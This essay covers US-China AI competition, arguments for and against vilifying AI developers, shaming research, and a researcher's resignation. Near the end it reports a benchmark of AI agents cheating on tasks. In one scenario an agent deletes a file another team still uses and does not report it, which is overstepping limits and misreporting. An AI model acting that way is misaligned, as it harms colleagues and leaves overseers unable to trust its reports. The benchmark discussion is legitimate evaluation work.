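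Chinese developers' safety practices also give reason for concern. Chinese regulators have concentrated on stopping models from producing politically unwelcome content, and have done less to measure catastrophic risks. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei criticised DeepSeek's model because it would generate information about biological weapons. He was criticising conduct, which DeepSeek could change by adding safeguards. DeepSeek also failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety assessment, but so did xAI and Mistral, so bad safety practice is not limited to China.

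It is fair to call the Chinese government authoritarian. This becomes villain framing of a developer when speakers attribute the Communist Party's aims to everyone who builds AI in China. Amodei's phrase "CCP-associated projects" makes it hard to tell the developers from the party. DeepSeek's engineers could not shed that association, whatever they published or fixed. But the party does have power over Chinese companies, so outsiders cannot simply assume that DeepSeek is independent.

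### Slowing down by the length of the lead

According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), Amodei still thought in January 2026 that slowing down was impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. By September he argued instead that democracies could slow down, but only by as much as their companies led Chinese ones. If they slowed down by more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Those projects might lose control of their AI, he wrote, and even if they did not, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

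A six-month lead would give American companies at most six extra months in total to spend on safety, however many models they build. This explains why Amodei combines his call for a slowdown with demands to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, stop smuggling and prevent the copying of American models. Each measure would lengthen the lead and allow a longer slowdown. Tarun Chhabra, who had advised the Biden White House on technology before he joined Anthropic, told the Senate that access to chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant" factor the United States could control (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic would like a lead of 12 to 24 months, although it admits that Chinese models are not far behind in intelligence.

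Unlike Dulles, Amodei is willing to negotiate, though he considers some agreements with Beijing more realistic than others. He told CBS News that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make weapons for bioterrorism, because "Even the Chinese don't want that". He also welcomed a hotline for reporting AI incidents. He is much less hopeful about coordinating the pace of development, because compliance is hard to verify. This order makes sense because both countries would suffer from an engineered epidemic whichever of them led in AI, whereas a country that kept a promise to slow down could lose its position to one that cheated.

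In his second essay, Amodei asked the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". These controls are supposed to give American companies time to be careful, but they are also the policy that Chinese officials resent most.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrated it. A slightly better model is not enough for military domination, which also requires factories, energy, allies and engineers. If AI became so powerful that none of those mattered, the United States might not be able to control it either. This is a good objection to treating every month of a Chinese lead as a disaster, but a weaker objection to concern about a long lead, which could spread from models to weapons and industry.

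Others doubt that China is racing to build AGI. Transformer points out that China's main AI plan, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI across the economy. The government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, and Chinese companies spend far less than American ones. However, published plans are not proof of intentions, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A company that keeps improving its products can also catch up without meaning to race.

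*America First* suggests that only the United States can produce a frontier model, so the country might be able to slow down without China's agreement. Fears that Chinese companies copy American models could support the same conclusion. If Chinese companies advance partly by learning from those models, they should also advance more slowly when American companies do. The American lead would then shrink by less than a month for each month of delay, and Amodei's limit would be too strict. How much less it would shrink depends on how much Chinese companies rely on copying, which outsiders cannot easily measure.

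### How the argument sounds in China

Two days after Amodei's first pacing essay, China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan (2026) notes in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry treated a chief executive's personal essay as if it were White House policy. Trump's officials were rejecting Amodei's slowdown that same week, so the US was less united than the ministry assumed.

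The state-owned Global Times also interviewed three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei asks for restrictions to slow China down while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that publish their models for anyone to use. Liu Shaoshan, who works on robotics in Shenzhen, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure". These criticisms served the Chinese government's position, and a state newspaper chose which ones to print. But Xiang identified a real tension in the proposal, and American critics have also raised Xiao's point about commercial interest.

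Zhang (2026) argues in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that Chinese observers often misread their American counterparts. Political analysts in Beijing search company accounts and opinion polls for a coordinated plan against China, and miss both the sincere beliefs and the infighting behind American policy. When Zhang told a Chinese acquaintance in the industry that Amodei wants democracies to lead because he believes in democracy, the man was baffled and asked if there was really nothing else to it. Chinese technologists had long assumed that the Americans shared their hopes for the technology, and many are now angry to find that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

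The angriest response came from Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the frontier developer DeepSeek. On 13 September he wrote on his blog that if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI, it would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies". The post spread widely, and several large Chinese news outlets covered it sympathetically. Most of the comments Zhang found supported Liu, and some called Anthropic "techno-fascist".

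Liu gave this fear as a reason for choosing DeepSeek and staying there. He also wrote that refusing to work on AI would achieve nothing, because other companies would build it anyway, so he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". In 2015 Altman had used the same reasoning to propose a competitor to Google. Again, a talented person worked for a leading developer's rival partly because he distrusted that developer, and this time the rival was in another country.

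It is hard to say how much of this anger American rhetoric caused. Zhang thinks Liu probably saw his comparison as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system. But Liu objected to a few companies keeping the best AI to themselves, and he might have done so even if Amodei had been polite. The chip restrictions also directly affect DeepSeek's work. Enthusiastic comments on a viral post are a poor sample of Chinese researchers' views, especially where censors can remove comments that disagree.

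American aims could alarm Beijing more than American insults do. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that an alliance of democracies gain a lead in AI, then offer its benefits to authoritarian countries that change their ways. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* suggests that under this plan, AI could defeat censorship in China and help citizens build a movement for democracy. The article approves of this, but a Chinese official who read it could reasonably conclude that an American victory would end the party's rule. In the race model, that official's enmity would be close to 1, which would give China a strong reason to cut back on safety to keep up.

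AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* therefore recommends reassuring Beijing that the United States will not use AI to threaten the party's authority at home, so that Chinese leaders feel they can be more careful. Many Americans would find that promise distasteful, and China might not believe it, because the next president could break it. Still, in the role-playing games described earlier, guarantees of this kind often seemed to make the best outcomes possible.

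American rhetoric can also weaken the people in China who most want safety rules. Samm Sacks, a China specialist quoted by Transformer, said a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained about Trump's new AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". The participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. Crocker heard much the same from his Iranian counterpart in 2002. The Shanghai remark is only one comment, reported second-hand, but rhetoric could plausibly damage cooperation in this way without changing any leader's mind.

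### Whether a common enemy unites American companies

Fear of an outsider could also bring rival American developers together. In a 1949 camp study, Sherif reduced hostility between two groups of boys by giving them an outside team to beat. But he preferred shared tasks, because uniting some groups against others can lead to larger conflicts.

American AI companies have united most clearly against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. In April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect such copying. Amodei's memo accusing Altman of lying had leaked a month earlier, but the quarrel did not stop their companies from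 working together.

The three companies may have cooperated for financial reasons rather than because they saw China as a common enemy, since copying takes business away from all of them wherever the copier is based. Shultz argues that distillation is a commercial concern which Amodei presents as a matter of national security. Distillation does raise some security concerns, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But helping one another catch copiers does not make the companies' own models safer.

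American companies also disagree about China. Musk responded to Anthropic's accusation by saying that Anthropic had itself stolen training data on a huge scale. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, while Nvidia, which wants to sell chips in China, calls the controls misguided, and a trade group representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has resisted tightening them. Each company seems to define the Chinese threat in a way that suits its business, or at least doesn't harm it.

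Fear of China gives American companies a reason to share information about theft and may help them accept common security standards. But it is also the main argument against joint restraint, because any agreement among American companies alone would leave out the competitor they fear most.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have kept talking about AI through years of mutual accusation. The main official contacts were these:

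| Date | Contact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **November 2023** | AI Safety Summit in Britain | Both signed a declaration, with more than two dozen other countries, that AI could cause catastrophic harm |
| **May 2024** | Talks between officials in Geneva | No agreement announced |
| **November 2024** | Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima | Both said humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
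| **May 2026** | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Agreement to hold new talks on AI safety |
| **20–21 September 2026** | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York | Proposal for a system to notify each other of AI incidents; agreement to keep talking |
| **Late September 2026** | Trump and Xi in Washington | Agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents |

Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause because China would not. Less than two weeks later, he led the American side in New York. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time. Bessent and Trump evidently thought the United States could exchange warnings with a rival they didn't trust to slow down.

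The talks concentrated on dangers that threaten both countries. Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reports that the United States wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) says the proposed system would cover AI incidents that threaten national security, and that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite accusations of theft. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which carries the Chinese state's account, called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", though diplomats often use "candid" when they have disagreed.

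The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at the Washington summit to create the incident channel and to use the term "super intelligence". They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They did not agree on common tests for AI models or a limit on the speed of development.

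Unofficial contacts have lasted longer. American and Chinese experts have met for seven years in a dialogue on AI and national security that resembles the Pugwash conferences. In *From Geneva* (2026), published by the American think tank Brookings, participant R. David Edelman discussed the two countries' shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. Brookings was still holding discussions on practical steps in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

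Participants give different reasons for the limited results. After the Geneva talks of 2024, China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, while the United States complained about China's misuse of AI. Neither complained mainly about the other's language. Lim and Kok list mistrust and competition among the obstacles. The Chinese participant in Shanghai blamed rhetoric for the difficulty of promoting safety within China, not for the failure of talks between governments. Export controls are the most frequent Chinese complaint, and would remain a grievance even if American officials spoke respectfully.

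Conflicting interests also explain much of why some forms of cooperation are harder than others. The United States and China both benefit from knowing that an unusual cyberattack came from a runaway AI rather than the other's military, which is why a channel for communicating about incidents was feasible. Joint standards are harder because each government wants influence over the rules. In 2026 Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Agreeing to slow AI development is harder still because neither government can yet verify that the other has done so.

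Hostile portrayals probably worsen these difficulties most where one side must rely on the other's word, as with the incident channel. If Beijing reported that an AI had escaped a Chinese company's control and was attacking American networks, officials in Washington would have to decide within hours whether to believe it. If they assumed that Chinese officials always deceive, they might take the warning as cover for a deliberate attack. Beijing could foresee this and decide not to call. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials have defended the talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may win support for the channel in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to say less when it calls.

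## The case for condemning reckless developers

Some developers may be reckless, and treating them gently has dangers, even though suspicion can make a government ignore a true warning. Defenders of harsh criticism think shame can restrain powerful people who ignore polite requests, and that the public needs to hear plainly who is putting it at risk.

### Stigma as a way to enforce norms

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who wrote the plea to "vilify" the people building AGI, argues that people blame wrongdoing on individuals, not on abstractions such as competitive pressure. If campaigners say that AI companies are recklessly risking the lives of everyone's children but won't call anyone at those companies wicked, he expects most listeners to conclude that the campaigners don't believe their own warning.

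Miller also expects stigma to change behaviour, because human groups have long used shame and exclusion against members who endanger the rest. In 2023 he argued that a moral backlash could slow AI development by making it harder for companies to recruit staff and raise money. People who quit, he said, could redeem themselves by telling the public what they had seen. When a critic objected that calling people evil would polarise the debate and close off communication, Miller agreed that it would, but he thought a decade of friendly persuasion had failed and that campaigners should use moral pressure while they still could.

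The argument that condemnation proves campaigners' sincerity is weak, because they can prove it in other ways, such as giving up a well-paid job. The claim that stigma changes behaviour is harder to dismiss. An OpenAI researcher who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) told Miller that the tactic would fail, and particularly resented the comparisons with Nazis that had come up in the discussion. But even if stigma only angers people who already work at a company, it might deter a student who is choosing a career.

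### What experiments on punishment found

In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether punishment sustains cooperation. They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 units of money to keep or put into a group project. Every unit in the project paid 0.4 units to each member, so a student lost 0.6 units by contributing one, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

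In some rounds the students could then pay to punish one another, and each unit they spent took three from the person they punished. The groups changed after every round, so a student who punished a free rider could not benefit if that person contributed more later. The students punished anyway, and most of the punishment came from above-average contributors and fell on below-average ones. In the last round with punishment, 39% of the students contributed everything they had, while in the last round without it, 59% contributed nothing.

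These results support Miller's view that people will make sacrifices to punish wrongdoers and that punishment can work. But every student could see exactly what the others had contributed, and free riders had little chance to retaliate.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game in 16 cities with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. In some cities, many participants punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some of this was probably revenge by low contributors on those they suspected of having punished them. With punishment allowed, participants contributed an average of 18 of their 20 tokens in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens. People punished cooperators more where the rule of law was weak and where tax evasion and fare dodging were more acceptable.

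No common authority can stop AI companies from taking this kind of revenge. When Anthropic mocked OpenAI's advertising plans, Altman accused Anthropic of dishonesty. Outsiders also see little of a company's safety work, so they may punish the wrong company. Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner (2012) found that the option to punish could leave groups worse off overall when members sometimes received false information about who had contributed.

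Players punished in these games lost money, but a company that is insulted may lose nothing. David Masclet and colleagues (2003) let players send one another points that expressed disapproval but did not affect earnings. At first this raised contributions about as much as fines did, but the effect of fines lasted longer. Disapproval alone can therefore work for a while, at least among students. Players also had to pay to impose fines, while a company that calls a competitor reckless may gain customers.

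### Shaming governments

Governments resemble frontier developers more than students do, because they are large organisations with much to lose and some ability to hide what they do. In *Sticks and Stones*, Emilie Hafner-Burton (2008) studied how governments in 145 countries responded between 1975 and 2000 when the United Nations, campaigners and the press publicised their human rights abuses. Many improved political rights, but few reduced killings, torture and disappearances, and some increased them. She suggested that some governments could not control the people who carried out the violence, while others used it to offset their reforms, for example by allowing an election and then terrorising the opposition.

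The effect of shaming is hard to measure because critics tend to focus on the worst abusers, whose conduct may have been getting worse anyway. But the pattern suggests that an organisation under criticism may change what is visible and easy to change, and leave the rest alone.

xAI's response to criticism could fit this pattern. The company published a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, a month after Marks and others complained that it had released the model without one. The complaints may have helped, although xAI had also just signed the safety chapter of a European Union code of practice. Either way, the document told outsiders more about xAI's testing without showing that its training had become more careful.

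### When a softer description misleads

If a company skips tests that it promised to run, and its critics say only that it has a different approach to risk, customers and legislators will think the company is safer than it is. A general rule against harsh words also helps careless companies more than careful ones, because careful companies do less that deserves them.

The public learns almost as little when critics routinely call careful developers reckless as when critics never use the word. Suppose one developer in five is reckless, and critics use the word for 90% of reckless developers and 10% of careful ones. A listener who hears a developer called reckless should then raise the probability that it is true from 20% to 69%. If critics are too polite to use the word at all, the probability stays at 20%. If they also use it for 60% of careful developers, because they dislike them or compete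 with them, hearing it raises the probability only to 27%.

Readers made a related objection to Critch's argument that promoting enmity around AI leads to conflict. One said that anyone who knew the history of Altman and Amodei could see that their relationship went beyond competition. The reader argued that avoiding this point would mean choosing words for their effects instead of their accuracy, which would distort what other people learned.

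Critch's scale leaves some room for honesty, because a speaker can decline to comment or choose a smaller audience without saying anything false. But if everyone who knows about a serious feud declines to comment, outsiders will be misinformed even though nobody has lied. A legislator deciding whether rival companies can run a standards body together needs to know how much their leaders distrust each other.

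Another reader pointed out that enmity is often one-sided. If a group hasn't noticed that another already treats it as an enemy, a warning may protect it even though the warning worsens relations. Someone else argued for striking back, since an aggressor who has been acting with impunity will then have a reason to negotiate. Critch accepted that telling people about their enemies can help them, but he did not think Yudkowsky's post about Hegseth and the AI leaders was that kind of warning, because Yudkowsky had been stirring up hostility to both sides.

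This objection to Critch is sound when the other side is hostile. But people in competition regularly overestimate their opponents' hostility, and a group that retaliates against a rival it wrongly believes is hostile may make that rival hostile. Anyone who warns that the other side is hostile should have good evidence of what it has done, not just an impression of what it feels.

The bluntest objection was that nobody looks for a compromise with a would-be murderer, and that people who insist on building something likely to destroy humanity are no different. One reply was that manslaughter is a closer comparison. The law punishes both, but a killer who wants the victim dead will look for another opportunity, while a dangerously careless person may stop after understanding the danger or facing a penalty. Another reader feared that calling developers murderers might lead them to accept the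 label and behave worse.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on social media. According to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. He wrote that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

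Coxon was easier to believe than a competitor would have been. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. He still owned OpenAI shares, but he had accused OpenAI too.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Hubinger as saying there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. But he said he believed the company was "trying its best", so he agreed about the danger without endorsing Coxon's charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. Senator Sanders agreed with Coxon the next day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development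 and ban superintelligence.

Coxon's accusation, the most widely read of the year, was harsh but mostly about conduct, and both companies could have answered it by slowing down. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He also said it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead.

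Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed a slower pace. The timing suggests that he helped bring this about, but the companies were already moving in that direction. Employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and OpenAI had paused its largest training run in August. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Amodei may have started his essay before Coxon resigned, since it ran to 3,800 words and proposed a detailed scheme for outside evaluators.

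Berkowitz mentions the unpopularity of data centres and public panic about doom, as well as the pressure from Congress. Coxon must have added to the panic, and he probably made it more awkward for Amodei to say nothing, since Anthropic's own staff were publicly agreeing with Coxon. The resignation therefore seems more likely to have affected when the chief executives spoke than what they believed. Early drafts of Amodei's essay could settle much of this, but nobody has published any.

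Even if Coxon did hasten the endorsements, his accusation was unusual. He gave up money to make it, which a rival company would not have done. He also blamed both companies equally, so neither could use his words against the other, and both had the same problem to solve. An accusation against only one might have led to another quarrel.

### Working with the companies

Many people who feared AI chose to work with the developers instead of denouncing them. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander compared this to a world in which oil companies and environmental campaigners belonged to one friendly community and went to the same parties. At the time, two of the largest AI safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI.

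Safety campaigners allied with some AI companies partly because they worried that if they slowed down the companies that listened to them, less careful companies or China might take the lead. Good relations also let safety researchers work on the most advanced models and gave them some hope of being heard in an emergency.

Critics think this closeness made safety advocates lenient. Miller blames friendship and also high salaries, which he thinks lead well-meaning people to ignore their doubts. Some of the personal ties were very close. When the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its director, Holden Karnofsky, lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky also joined OpenAI's board. This doesn't prove that he went easy on the company, but it gave outsiders good reason to wonder whether he did.

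The alliance did not always lead to leniency. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. His return within days suggests that safety advocates had overestimated how much power a board seat gave them. Coxon and Hubinger could also describe the danger with some authority because they had worked at the companies. If everyone who worried about AI had refused to work there, the public would have had to rely on people with less reason to raise the alarm.

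### Condemning what developers do

One of Miller's critics proposed a middle position of calling the work and its goals evil but not, in most cases, the people. Those who take this position can be as severe as Miller, calling a training run indefensible and saying that people who ignored expert warnings will be responsible for the results. But developers can end the criticism by changing what they do.

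The criminologist John Braithwaite developed a similar idea in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989). He distinguished stigmatising shaming, which treats the offender as a bad person and an outcast, from reintegrative shaming, which condemns the offence but still treats the offender with respect, and ends with forgiveness. He argued that stigma drives offenders towards others who share it and approve of what they did. Staff at an AI company who hear only that they are evil might likewise stop listening to anyone outside the industry.

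Toni Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) tested the theory on Australian nursing homes, which are regulated, as AI companies may increasingly be. Homes complied better after visits from inspectors who expressed strong disapproval but treated managers with respect. Inspectors who stigmatised managers had less success, as did those who were tolerant and understanding. This counts against both Miller's approach and tolerance without disapproval.

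The results for individuals are less consistent. In experiments in Canberra, Lawrence Sherman, Heather Strang and colleagues randomly assigned offenders either to court or to a Braithwaite-style meeting with the people they had harmed. The meetings greatly reduced later offending by young violent offenders, made no clear difference for young thieves, and were followed by slightly more offending among drink-drivers.

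In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison that shows how critics can condemn conduct without making claims about character. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up storage space. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The table gives some of the results.

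| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | Google | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | xAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

These results are damning for some models, but they don't divide the developers into heroes and villains. Google made both the worst model in the test and one that cheated in only 8% of runs. Its newest models were also among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads. A developer with a bad score can train a better model, and the next test will show the improvement. The tracker is meant to help developers set common safety standards, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато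 менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). A company would find it hard to write such standards with people who had declared it evil.

The test has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the order near the top is uncertain. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking them. It pays for the public tests under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private tests to AI developers. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the first four places. A company with a poor score could use these limits to dismiss the results, even though they don't make the results wrong, so a second group should repeat the test.

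A high score is also weak evidence of why a model cheats. xAI may not have known how often Grok 4.7 cheated. Now that Gray Swan has published the figure, xAI can no longer claim ignorance, and if its next models cheat as often, critics will have better evidence that the company is careless. Criticism of a developer's conduct can therefore support a harsher judgement later.

Ian Ayres and Braithwaite recommended a similar escalation for regulators in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator should begin with persuasion, move to warnings and fines if the company does not respond, and take away its licence as a last resort. If the company complies at any stage, the regulator should return to gentler treatment. No American agency licenses frontier developers, so if a developer ignores Gray Swan's results, its critics can warn customers and recruits but cannot make it stop.
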